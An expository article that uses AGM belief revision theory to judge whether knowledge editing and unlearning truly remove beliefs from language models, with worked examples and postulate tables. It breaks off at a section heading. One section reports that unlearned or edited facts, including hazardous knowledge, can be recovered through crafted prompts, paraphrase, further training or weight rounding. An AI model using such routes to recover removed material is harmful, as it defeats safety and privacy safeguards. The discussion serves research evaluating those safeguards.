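# Belief revision theory as a test of whether edited language models give up a belief

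## Editing and unlearning in language models, and the logic of changing beliefs

Belief revision theory is a field of logic and philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs, either by adding a new one or by giving up an old one. Its standard form, AGM theory, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), who set it out in *On the logic of theory change*. The core of the theory is a short list of postulates, conditions that every rational change of belief should satisfy.

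Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. During training they also acquire facts, which are stored in some form in billions of numerical parameters, called weights, rather than as readable sentences. Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it treats a chosen fact differently, usually by altering its weights. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe model editing as "essentially belief revision". If they are right, belief revision theory, which logicians have worked on since the 1980s, should supply a test of whether an edited model has given up a belief, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

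### What an edit does

Work on editing breaks knowledge into individual facts, each a triplet of a subject, a relation and an object. "Wyatt's father is Xavier" becomes (Wyatt, father, Xavier). Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented Wyatt, Xavier and about a hundred relatives in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* to study facts that follow from other facts.

In practice, as Hase and colleagues explain, an edit changes a model's answer to a prompt. The developer picks a prompt that corresponds to the fact, such as "Wyatt's father is", and updates the weights until the model completes it with the new answer, such as "Daniel", instead of the old one. A little further training on that sentence can be enough.

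*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more surgical method, ROME. Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They ran the model on a prompt about the Space Needle, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the answer went wrong, and then restored the original internal states one at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. The middle layers mattered most, at the point where the model processes the end of the subject's name. ROME treats one component of such a layer as a memory that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value v, which represents what the model recalls about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a new v that produces the answer "Paris". It then replaces the component's weight matrix W with a matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk = v holds exactly,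 while changing the other stored pairs as little as possible. On 10,000 test records, the edited model, GPT-2 XL, gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time, against 22.2 percent before editing.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four families of editing methods. ROME belongs to one of them. A second family trains a separate editor network to predict the right change of weights. A third stores new knowledge in components added to the model, and a fourth stores it in an external memory that the system consults when it answers. The last two kinds leave the original weights alone, so whatever encoded the old fact is still there. They may still be the better engineering choice, because the same paper found that methods that altered the model's own weights consistently damaged its core capabilities, and that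 a simple retrieval system outperformed all of them.

Researchers usually check an edit by asking the model questions. Reliability is the share of edited prompts that now get the new answer, and generalization is the same share for paraphrases of those prompts. Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Portability measures whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning, for example by answering "Who are Daniel's children?" after an edit that names Daniel as someone's parent. Many studies leave portability out, according to Ren, Song and colleagues.

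Locality and portability conflict. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) states the aim of editing as encoding one triplet "without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge". Nobody would want this literally, because it would leave conclusions in place after the edit removed the reasons for them. For example, a model may count Wyatt as Camila's child because her husband, Xavier, is his father. If an edit makes Daniel Wyatt's father, the model loses that reason and should no longer draw the conclusion from it. The changes that an edit to one fact requires in other facts are its ripple effects, and identifying them requires an account of which facts follow from which.

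### What unlearning does

Unlearning has a strict definition, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026) defend in *Position*, but the term is often used more loosely. Let D be the data that a developer trained the model on, and F the part of D that the model should forget. Under the strict definition, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on D without F. Retraining a large model for every unlearning request would cost far too much, so the methods in use try to approximate the retrained model.

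One common method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in F less probable. Too much of it ruins the model's general usefulness, so developers usually combine it with ordinary training on material the model should keep. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", train it on wrong answers, or redirect its internal states when a forbidden subject comes up. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts all these methods by intention. Removal-intended methods, including gradient ascent, are meant to eliminate the knowledge itself, while suppression-intended methods are meant only to control what the model outputs, even though it may still encode the knowledge. The survey also discusses findings that many removal-intended methods behave, in effect, like suppression.

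Much of what is called unlearning has no definite F. A request to forget a novelist, or how to make a bomb, specifies a topic, and somebody has to decide where the topic ends. Yoon and colleagues point out that the same trouble arises for single facts, because facts entail one another. For example, should a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France? They treat this as a question of policy, but it is also directly a question about logical consequence.

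### Why a silent model may not be enough

Suppressing what a model says is enough for some purposes, but it may not be enough for data protection. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the regulation also requires personal data to be accurate. The privacy group noyb relied on the accuracy requirement in a complaint about ChatGPT, which had falsely described a man as a murderer of children. According to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, noyb said OpenAI had previously told it that the company could not correct or erase incorrect information, only "block" it on certain prompts. A lawyer for the group objected that companies cannot hide false information from users while they "internally still process" it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*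 (2024) makes a related point about legislation in general, that anyone who treats removal and suppression as interchangeable will misjudge what an unlearning method can do for compliance.

The other motive is safety. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) considers unlearning as a way to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks, or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and finds that it is not a complete solution. A person who wants such knowledge will keep trying after the first refusal, so it matters whether the model still contains it.

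Information that a model appears to have lost through editing or unlearning can often be recovered. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) introduces the term "superficial editing" for edits that look successful until a carefully constructed prompt brings back the original answer, and demonstrates the effect in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For unlearning, Yoon and colleagues collect results in which supposedly forgotten content was recovered by paraphrasing the prompt, changing its language, training the model a little more, or even rounding its weights to save memory. *Do LLMs Really Forget* (2026) proposes an explanation based on information theory. The last stage of the network, which turns internal states into words, can become insensitive to a concept, so that the output carries almost no information about it. The internal states depend on the rest of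 the network, so the amount of information they carry about the concept can stay well above zero.

High scores for forgetting do not show that a belief is gone either. Most evaluations count a failure to give the old answer as success, so a model that refuses every question scores very well. A model retrained without the data would not refuse everything, and would sometimes guess right or partly right. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that evaluating the model alone cannot establish removal in systems that also have memory, retrieval and tools, or show that the information will not return with a later update. All of this evidence concerns ways a belief may survive, but it does not define what it would mean for the belief to be gone, which is the question the logicians' work addresses.

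### Belief sets and belief bases

AGM theory represents beliefs by sentences of a formal language. Four sentences about the family are enough to show how it works:

- h: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- f: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- r: If Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, then Wyatt is Camila's child. In symbols, (h ∧ f) → c.
- c: Wyatt is Camila's child.

The agent starts with h, f and r, and c follows from them.

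For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of all its logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three conditions on Cn. Every sentence in A is among the consequences of A. Adding sentences to A never removes a consequence. Taking the consequences of Cn(A) adds nothing new, so Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A). Cn(A) also includes everything derivable from A in ordinary truth-functional logic.

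A belief set is a set K that contains everything that follows from it, so K = Cn(K). For the family, K = Cn({h, f, r}). This set contains c, but also endless uninteresting sentences such as "Wyatt is Camila's child or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) observes that belief sets are almost always infinite. No computer can store an infinite set sentence by sentence, and no person believes all the consequences of their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore proposed reading a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than the agent actually believes.

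A belief base is a set of sentences that the agent holds in their own right, and it need not contain everything that follows from them. In the base {h, f, r}, the belief c is only derived, so it is lost automatically if the base no longer supports it. Different bases can produce the same belief set. The base {h, f, c}, in which the agent holds c separately, perhaps from having read it somewhere, has exactly the same consequences as {h, f, r}, because c by itself implies the conditional r. If f is deleted from both, c still follows from the second base but not from the first. An agent's beliefs at a given moment therefore do not determine how they will change. The difference between a fact that a language model memorized and one that it works out from others may be of this kind.

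### Contraction

The theory has three operations. Expansion, written K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds a sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, written K÷p, removes p without adding its negation. Revision, written K∗p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it. Expansion has an exact definition, but contraction and revision each have many possible definitions, and the postulates narrow these down. Contraction has six basic postulates. In the formulas, ∈ means "is a member of", ⊆ means "is part of", and Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths, which follow from no premises.

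| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | Giving up a belief adds no new ones. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ Cn(K), then K÷p = K | If the agent did not believe p, nothing changes. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(K÷p) | Unless p is a logical truth, the remaining beliefs do not imply it. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Giving up either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result. |
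| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Adding p back restores every original belief. |

Two supplementary postulates relate giving up "p and q" to giving up p and giving up q separately. Under conjunctive overlap, any belief kept both when giving up p and when giving up q is also kept when giving up "p and q" ((K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p ∧ q)). Under conjunctive inclusion, if p does not remain after giving up "p and q", then every belief that does remain is also kept when giving up p alone (if p ∉ K÷(p ∧ q), then K÷(p ∧ q) ⊆ K÷p).

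Of the postulates, success bears most obviously on unlearning. To give up c, the agent must stop asserting it and also give up enough of h, f and r that c no longer follows from them. The strict definition of unlearning, which Yoon and colleagues defend, does not require this. Suppose that F contains only the statement that Wyatt is Camila's child, and that the rest of the training data contains the facts about Xavier. A model retrained without F might well still infer c. An unlearned model that did the same would meet the strict definition, but it would not have contracted its beliefs by c.

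Recovery is meant to prevent needless losses, but philosophers dispute it more than any other postulate. A belief set can satisfy it because the set contains everything its beliefs entail. Since K contains f, it also contains the conditional "if Wyatt is Camila's child, then Wyatt's father is Xavier". This conditional can stay when c and f are removed, so adding c back also restores f.

### Revision, and the contraction inside it

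Revision also has six basic postulates.

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent believes nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new one and what follows from them together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent simply adds it. |
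| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is consistent | The result contains a contradiction only if p itself does. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K∗p = K∗q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same result. |

The two supplementary postulates, superexpansion and subexpansion, compare revising by "p and q" with revising by p and then adding q. Superexpansion is the condition that K∗(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q. Subexpansion is the condition that the reverse inclusion holds whenever K∗p does not imply ¬q, that is, whenever ¬q ∉ Cn(K∗p).

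Falakh and colleagues reduce the postulates to three principles, in order of priority: the agent accepts the new information, avoids contradiction, and preserves as many prior beliefs as possible. The last is the principle of minimal change. The postulates are all norms, and people often break them. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, calls real-life revisions that break them irrational.

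Contraction and revision are not independent of each other. The standard way to construct a revision is the Levi identity:

K∗p = Cn((K÷¬p) ∪ {p})

To accept p, an agent first gives up its negation, then adds p and draws the consequences. If the agent learns that Wyatt is not Camila's child, ¬c, it first contracts by ¬¬c, which by extensionality is the same as contracting by c, and then adds ¬c. The companion Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ (K∗¬p), defines contraction in terms of revision. After giving up p, the agent keeps the beliefs it would still hold if it came to accept ¬p. *Belief Revision Theory* (2021) contains computer-checked proofs of both identities and of all the theorems in the 1985 paper.

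Editing a language model resembles revision, since the developer wants the model to accept a new fact in place of an old one. Unlearning resembles contraction, which, in the words of *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (2026), "removes a belief without asserting its negation". Some methods labelled unlearning are closer to revision, though. If a developer makes a model "forget" a fact by training it on a wrong answer, the model gains a new belief, and the inclusion postulate does not allow contraction to add beliefs.

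Under the Levi identity, revising by a sentence that contradicts existing beliefs includes a contraction, so an edit that replaces one fact with another should include unlearning. For example, changing Wyatt's father from Xavier to Daniel adds a sentence that contradicts f only because the agent also believes that nobody has two fathers. The agent has to give up f or that belief before adding the new sentence. An edit that skips this step is an expansion. If the agent's beliefs formed a belief set, it would then believe every sentence in the language, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A superficially edited model can answer "Daniel" to one prompt and "Xavier" to another without coming to believe everything, so it looks more like an inconsistent belief base, which can hold two incompatible sentences.

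### Which beliefs should go?

The postulates constrain a contraction without singling one out. To see how much room they leave, return to the base {h, f, r} and ask the agent to give up c. Minimal change suggests keeping as large a part of the base as possible, so consider the subsets that do not imply c and would imply it if one put back any sentence that is missing. There are three:

- {h, f}, which keeps both facts about Xavier and drops the rule;
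- {h, r}, which drops the belief that Xavier is Wyatt's father;
- {f, r}, which drops the belief that Xavier is Camila's husband.

Logicians call these subsets remainders, and the set of them is the remainder set, A⊥c. In general, A⊥p contains every subset of A that does not imply p and is not part of a larger subset of A that also does not imply p.

An agent who wanted to lose as little as possible would pick a single remainder. On belief sets this policy, maxichoice contraction, turns out to have implausible properties. The opposite policy, full meet contraction, keeps only what all the remainders have in common, and in the example that is nothing at all. The central idea of the 1985 paper lies between these extremes. A selection function γ picks out the best remainders, one or more, and the agent keeps the sentences that all of the selected ones share:

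K÷p = ⋂ γ(K⊥p)

This construction is called partial meet contraction. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that, for belief sets, the operations that satisfy the six basic postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions. If the selection function γ always chooses the best remainders under a transitive ordering, the supplementary postulates also hold. The same construction works on belief bases, but the recovery postulate fails there.

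There are seven ways to select at least one of the three remainders, and in the family example each gives a different result. The table shows five of them, and what happens if the agent then accepts that Wyatt is not Camila's child.

| Selected remainders | What stays in the base | What follows once the agent adds ¬c |
|---|---|---|
| {h, f} | h and f | The rule is false |
| {h, r} | h and r | Xavier is not Wyatt's father |
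| {f, r} | f and r | Xavier is not Camila's husband |
| {h, r} and {f, r} | r | Xavier is not both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father |
| All three | Nothing | Nothing beyond ¬c and its own consequences |

Every row is a legitimate partial meet contraction. Even the first is sensible, since Xavier may have had Wyatt with someone else. The four sentences give no logical reason to prefer one row over another, yet the agents in the second and third rows end up with opposite opinions about Xavier's marriage.

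So choosing which beliefs to give up requires information from outside logic. Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how useful each is in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs in natural laws should generally be kept over beliefs in single facts, because laws explain more. If r is treated as the law in the family example, this rules out the first row, but it doesn't determine whether to give up the marriage or the paternity. Wu and colleagues hold the rules fixed and let an unlearning method remove only facts. A method gets full credit for removing any minimal set of facts that makes the target impossible to deduce.

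Almeida and Casals (2026) remark in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM theory requires an entrenchment ordering or a selection function but gives limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. With a language model, a tester would have to find such an ordering in the model's behaviour or supply one.

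## The view that the AGM postulates can be turned into tests

A tester can use the AGM postulates without knowing which beliefs an edited model should have given up. The postulates restrict the outcome of a rational revision, whatever ordering or selection function the agent used, so the tester only has to question the model before and after an edit and look for violations. A model that violates the consistency postulate, for example, may still hold the old belief alongside the new one. The case for testing models this way begins with the early papers on editing, whose requirements resemble the postulates.

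### Requirements in the early editing papers

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted an edited model to change its answer to a question only if one of the revised facts influences that answer. This allows the model to also change its answers about whatever follows from a revised fact. But they measured only how often the model gave the new answer, kept its other answers, and gave the new answer to paraphrases of the question. They called agreement across paraphrases "consistency", a word logicians use differently.

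Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, measured much the same things under the names reliability, locality and generality. After one edit to make the model name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice president. They also acknowledged that paraphrases cannot show whether a model uses the new fact to answer other questions, such as whether a model edited to name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister correctly answers "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?"

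Meng and colleagues made locality harder to satisfy by asking about similar subjects, for which the old answer is correct. For instance, after changing Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, they checked what the model wrote about another physicist, Robert Millikan. When they simply trained GPT-J further on new facts, it preferred the new answer to the old one in every case. But for similar subjects, it preferred the correct answer only 10.3 percent of the time, down from 83 percent before editing. They also report a "consistency" score, which compares the words in the model's output with those in reference texts.

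None of these papers tested logical consistency, although the question about Boris Johnson comes close. The field has mostly kept their criteria. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still lists reliability, generality and locality as its core criteria. A supporter of the AGM approach can say that the postulates make precise what these criteria were meant to capture and show what the criteria leave out.

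### From postulates to measurements

Suppose that a developer edits a model so that it accepts a sentence p. The revision postulates then suggest the following measurements.

| Postulate | What a tester would check | Nearest standard metric |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The model gives the new answer. | Reliability |
| Extensionality | Editing in p, or a logically equivalent sentence instead, produces models with the same beliefs. | Generalization, in part |
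| Consistency | The model does not assert the old answer as well as the new one, or anything else incompatible with p. | None |
| Closure | The model accepts what follows from its beliefs, including p. | Portability, in part |
| Inclusion | If p contradicted nothing, the model gains no beliefs except p and what follows from p and its old beliefs. | Locality, in part |
| Vacuity | If p contradicted nothing, the model also loses no beliefs. | Locality, in part |
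| Superexpansion and subexpansion | Editing in "p and q" has the same result as editing in p and then adding q, provided that q is compatible with the beliefs after the first edit. | None |

Even the success postulate, which looks the easiest to measure, requires deciding when a model believes something. As Hase and colleagues point out, an agent in AGM theory either believes a sentence or does not. A language model, however, assigns probabilities to possible answers. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) notes that researchers typically count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, but a model can meet this condition even if a third answer is the most probable. The paper therefore requires the model's output to match the new answer exactly.

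Success is also harder to satisfy when several facts are edited at once. With Mitchell and colleagues' editing method, a small model called BART gave the right new answers, including to paraphrases, 98 percent of the time after one edit, but only 67 percent after 125 simultaneous edits. If we treat the 125 facts as one conjunction, the model has to accept all of them to satisfy success and closure.

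To test extensionality, a tester would edit one copy of the model with p and another copy with an equivalent sentence, then compare everything the two copies believe. The usual paraphrase test is not quite the same, because the tester makes one edit and asks two questions, which shows whether the model recognizes the new fact in other words. Meng and colleagues report a limitation of ROME that would show up in a comparison of two edits. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are equivalent, so a rational agent would need only one edit to change both. The model stores them separately, so a developer has to make two.

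The closest existing measurement of consistency comes from *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025). It counts an edit as successful only if the model's continuation, up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), contains the new answer and never mentions the old one. This detects models that begin with the new answer and then revert. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once, passed 90.9 percent of the time when no text preceded the prompt, but only 46.4 percent when the preceding text contained the old answer. Comparing probabilities on the prompt alone would not have shown this drop.

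*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests consistency differently, with negated prompts. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model that completes "The Space Needle is not in the city of" with "Paris" has probably learned to produce the word rather than to believe that the Space Needle is there. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success of editing comes from such shortcuts. Neither test covers the whole postulate, which applies to all of an agent's beliefs together. A thorough tester would check whether the model's answers to many separate questions could all be true at once.

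Closure goes well beyond the standard metrics, although some researchers have begun to include it. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines generality to include both paraphrases and any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact. Separate benchmarks now test a sample of these consequences.

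### What the postulates allow an edit to destroy

Inclusion and vacuity match locality only if the new sentence contradicts nothing the model believed. Most edits replace an old answer, so vacuity does not apply to them. Inclusion still applies, but it excludes nothing, because K+p is inconsistent and so contains every sentence.

In that case the postulates permit enormous losses. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) discusses full meet revision, which responds to a contradiction by keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. This method satisfies all eight revision postulates, and the logician Hans Rott has called it "amnesic". An edit that erased everything a model knew except the new fact could pass every test in the table above, but it would fail an ordinary locality test completely.

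The standard metric is therefore stricter than the postulates in the most common case, and a tester should keep it but choose its questions well. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) illustrates its metrics with an edit about the fictional universe Superman belongs to, and the unrelated question is who holds the Major League Baseball home run record. Damage is more likely to appear in answers about subjects similar to the edited one, as Meng and colleagues argue.

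Inclusion and vacuity are still useful. A tester can add facts about invented people, about whom the model has no prior beliefs, and check that nothing else changes. A tester can also make the same edit twice. If the first edit worked, p no longer contradicts anything the model believes, so by inclusion and vacuity the second edit should have no effect. This check takes little effort and applies even to edits that replaced an old answer.

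### Repeated revision

The AGM postulates put few constraints on how one revision should affect the next. The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in the 1990s to address this. In the versions below, the agent learns p first and q second, and K stands for the agent's beliefs and its ranking of the alternatives by plausibility.

- DP1: If q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. Learning p first makes no difference if the agent then learns something at least as specific.
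- DP2: If q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q. Learning p first makes no difference if the agent then learns something that contradicts it.
- DP3: If p ∈ K∗q, then p ∈ (K∗p)∗q. If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it also believes p after learning both.
- DP4: If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then ¬p ∉ (K∗p)∗q. If learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, learning p first does not change that.

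DP2 suggests a test in which a developer makes an edit and then reverses it. Suppose a model believes that Wyatt's father is Xavier. One edit replaces Xavier with Daniel, and a second restores Xavier. By DP2, the result should be the same as if only the second edit had been made. That edit alone would have changed nothing, because the model already believed that Xavier was the father, so the model should answer every question as it did at the start. Measuring reliability, generalization and locality after a single edit does not test this.

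Full meet revision fails the test. After the first edit, the agent believes only that Wyatt's father is Daniel and not Xavier, and what follows from that. After the second, it believes only that his father is Xavier and not Daniel, and what follows from that. It has lost its belief about Camila's husband, which neither edit contradicted. Aravanis proves in general that full meet revision violates the Darwiche–Pearl postulates taken together. These postulates therefore rule out one extreme form of forgetting that the original eight AGM postulates allow, although detecting it takes two edits.

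### Postulates for editing a classifier

Logicians have already worked out postulates for editing a simpler kind of machine learning system. Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023), in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, consider programs that sort cases into positive and negative on the basis of yes-or-no features. A logical formula φ can represent such a classifier if it is true of exactly the positive cases. An expert then supplies a batch of cases, μ, that should be positive, and an edit produces a new classifier φ ⋄ μ. Schwind and colleagues propose four postulates for it:

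- P1: Every case in μ comes out positive.
- P2: If φ already classified all of them as positive, nothing changes.
- P3: Replacing φ or μ with an equivalent formula makes no difference.
- P4: If the edited classifier also accepts another batch ψ, then editing with μ and ψ together would have had the same result.

P1 corresponds to success, P3 to extensionality, and P2 and P4 to minimal change. The consistency postulate has no counterpart, because even a formula that is true of no cases represents a possible classifier, one that rejects everything. Vacuity had to be rewritten. Under the original postulate, an agent that learns something compatible with its beliefs ends up with the conjunction of the two, but a classifier edited this way would reject every formerly positive case outside the new batch.

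The main result, a representation theorem, describes every edit operator that satisfies the postulates, much as the theorem about partial meet contraction does for belief sets. Let [φ] be the set of cases that φ accepts. An edit operator satisfies P1 to P4 exactly when each classifier φ has a function f such that [φ ⋄ μ] = f([μ]) and the following conditions hold for all sets of cases W and W′. The set f(W) contains W. If φ already accepts all of W, then f(W) = [φ]. Equivalent classifiers have the same function. Finally, if W ⊆ W′ ⊆ f(W), then f(W′) = f(W).

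Their example is a bank's program for approving loans. It checks whether applicants have a high income, own their home, have no debts and have repaid an earlier loan. It approves only applicants who meet the first three conditions, who make up two of the sixteen possible profiles. An experienced employee knows that the bank should also lend to Bob, who has no debts and has repaid a loan, and to Cindy and Dan, who own their homes and have repaid loans. None of the three has a high income. The table shows five ways to edit the program.

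| Edit operator | Who gets a loan after the edit | Profiles approved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Everyone approved before, and anyone with exactly Bob's profile or Cindy and Dan's | 4 |
| Min-generalization | Anyone who has repaid a loan and either owns a home or has no debts | 6 |
| Dilation | Anyone with a high income, a home or no debts | 14 |
| Drastic | Only people with Bob's profile or Cindy and Dan's | 2 |
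| Trivial | Everyone | 16 |

Dilation extends approval to profiles that differ from an approved one in one feature, then two, until it includes all the new customers, which takes two steps here. Min-generalization compares each new customer with the most similar profile that the program already approved, and approves everyone who has the features the two share. Bob and his closest approved profile both have no debts and a repaid loan, while Cindy and Dan each have a home and a repaid loan in common with theirs.

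All five operators, including the drastic one, which discards the bank's original policy, satisfy the four postulates. Even the more moderate min-generalization withdraws approval from a debt-free homeowner with a high income who has not repaid an earlier loan. So testing against the postulates can reveal an irrational edit, but an edit that satisfies them may still be bad.

This work does not transfer easily to language models. Decision trees, random forests and some binary neural networks can be converted into formulas with the same outputs, but a large language model writes free text about an open-ended range of subjects. More importantly, the work has no consistency postulate. The main worry about edited language models is that an old belief may survive alongside the new one, which cannot happen in a classifier that gives each case a single verdict.

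### Training as a series of revisions

Aravanis applies belief revision to training itself. He considers small neural networks with binary inputs and a single output, which a threshold turns into 0 or 1. The network's behaviour at any moment corresponds to a logical formula, and so to a belief set. Each weight update changes the belief set from K₁ to K₂. In earlier work he showed that there are always sentences p and q such that K₂ = (K₁∗p)÷q, where ∗ is full meet revision and ÷ is full meet contraction. The newer paper replaces these with better-behaved operations that satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and their counterparts for contraction.

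The new theorem holds on the condition that, for any three stages of training, in order, every input on which the second stage disagrees with the third is one on which the first also disagreed with the third. Roughly, the network never unlearns something that it will later have to learn again. Aravanis illustrates this with a network that learns whether at least two of three inputs are 1. At first it answered 1 to all eight combinations, four of them wrongly. Its errors then fell to three, two and finally none, and it never repeated an error that it had corrected. A second network, which learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones in 30 tiny images, also met the condition.

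These theorems show that suitable sentences exist, and the proof constructs them from the belief sets before and after each update. They do not show that training computes a revision. The older theorem covers every possible update, including one that ruins the network, so it is no evidence that a particular update was rational. The condition on errors is more useful for testing, since a network can fail it. Aravanis presents it as a regularity often observed in practice, with no guarantee. His examples are also tiny compared with a language model, which has too many possible inputs to check one by one.

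### A benchmark built on the postulates

*AGM-Bench* (2026) applies the postulates directly to language models. It contains 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity, in which a model must update its conclusions given new, possibly contradictory information. The benchmark covers success, consistency, inclusion, vacuity, extensionality, preservation (defined here as unrelated beliefs staying stable) and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. It does not cover closure, the postulate most relevant to the consequences of an edit.

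All seven models tested satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation, meaning they changed more than they should have. Repeated revision caused two severe problems. Models kept retracted information, and they gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained for reasoning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but deteriorated faster over successive revisions. Both date from January 2025, so newer models may do better.

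This is the best evidence so far that the postulates can distinguish good revision from bad in language models. However, it concerns premises given in the prompt, not edits to weights. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* makes the same distinction between its own subject, how models maintain beliefs in context when the supporting evidence is withdrawn, and editing and unlearning, which change knowledge stored in parameters. A retracted premise usually remains in the prompt, and the model has to disregard it. After an edit to the weights, the prompt contains no such premise, but the old fact may still be encoded in the network. Success rates on one task therefore do not predict success rates on the other. The results apply most directly to editing methods that leave the weights unchanged and supply new facts in the prompt.

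The benchmark's design is more applicable to edited models than its results are. Because the scenarios are synthetic, the tester can work out exactly what follows from the premises. A researcher could train a model on a similar set of invented facts, edit one of them in the weights, and ask the same questions. The prompt version would serve as a control. If the unedited model revises correctly when it reads the facts and the correction in a prompt, but the edited model gets the consequences wrong, the edit probably caused the errors. If both fail, the model may be bad at the reasoning, and the failure would be little evidence about whether the edit removed the old belief.

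## The view that recovery is the wrong demand on a given-up belief

None of the tests so far involves recovery, the postulate that giving up a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief. Recovery is a condition on contraction, so it is more relevant to unlearning than to editing. Many logicians deny that rational agents have to satisfy it. Unlearning researchers use what seems to be the opposite standard, since they treat the easy return of removed information as evidence that the model never lost it.

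### Why AGM theory includes recovery

Without recovery, the basic postulates for contraction would allow absurd losses of belief. *Revising the AGM Postulates* (Fermé 1999) describes an operation that satisfies the other five postulates. When used to remove p, it changes nothing if the agent does not believe p, and otherwise removes everything except the logical truths. An agent that gave up the belief that Wyatt is Camila's child in this way would also forget the capital of France. Recovery excludes the operation, because adding back the belief about Wyatt would not restore the one about France. The postulate also fits some everyday cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone believes there is a dollar in her pocket, stops believing it, and later believes it again. Her beliefs then seem to be the same as at the start.

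Partial meet contraction, which keeps the beliefs that all the selected remainders share, always satisfies recovery on a belief set. If K does not contain p, or if p is a logical truth, contraction leaves K unchanged, so there is nothing to restore. So suppose that K contains p, p is not a logical truth, and q is any belief in K.

1. Since q implies p→q and K contains everything that follows from it, K contains p→q.
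2. Let B be any remainder, that is, a largest possible part of K that does not imply p. Suppose that B lacks p→q. Because B is as large as possible, adding p→q to it would make it imply p.
3. It follows that B on its own implies (p→q)→p.
4. By Peirce's law, ((p→q)→p)→p is a truth of classical logic. If p is true, the whole formula is true. If p is false, then p→q is true, so (p→q)→p is false, and the whole formula is again true.
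5. B therefore implies p, which no remainder does. So every remainder contains p→q.
6. K÷p keeps what the selected remainders share, so it contains p→q. Adding p back gives q.

The proof works for any selection of remainders. Selecting all of them gives full meet contraction, which removes the most beliefs and keeps only those in K that follow from ¬p. An agent that gave up the belief that Wyatt is Camila's child this way would no longer believe that Paris is the capital of France, only that if Wyatt is Camila's child, then Paris is the capital of France. This satisfies recovery, because the conditional restores the belief about Paris once the agent again accepts that Wyatt is Camila's child. Fermé asks how recovery can guarantee minimal change if it allows contractions that keep as much as maxichoice and as little as full meet. It seems that it can't, because it rules out only the losses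 that adding p back would not repair.

### Cleopatra's children and George's crimes

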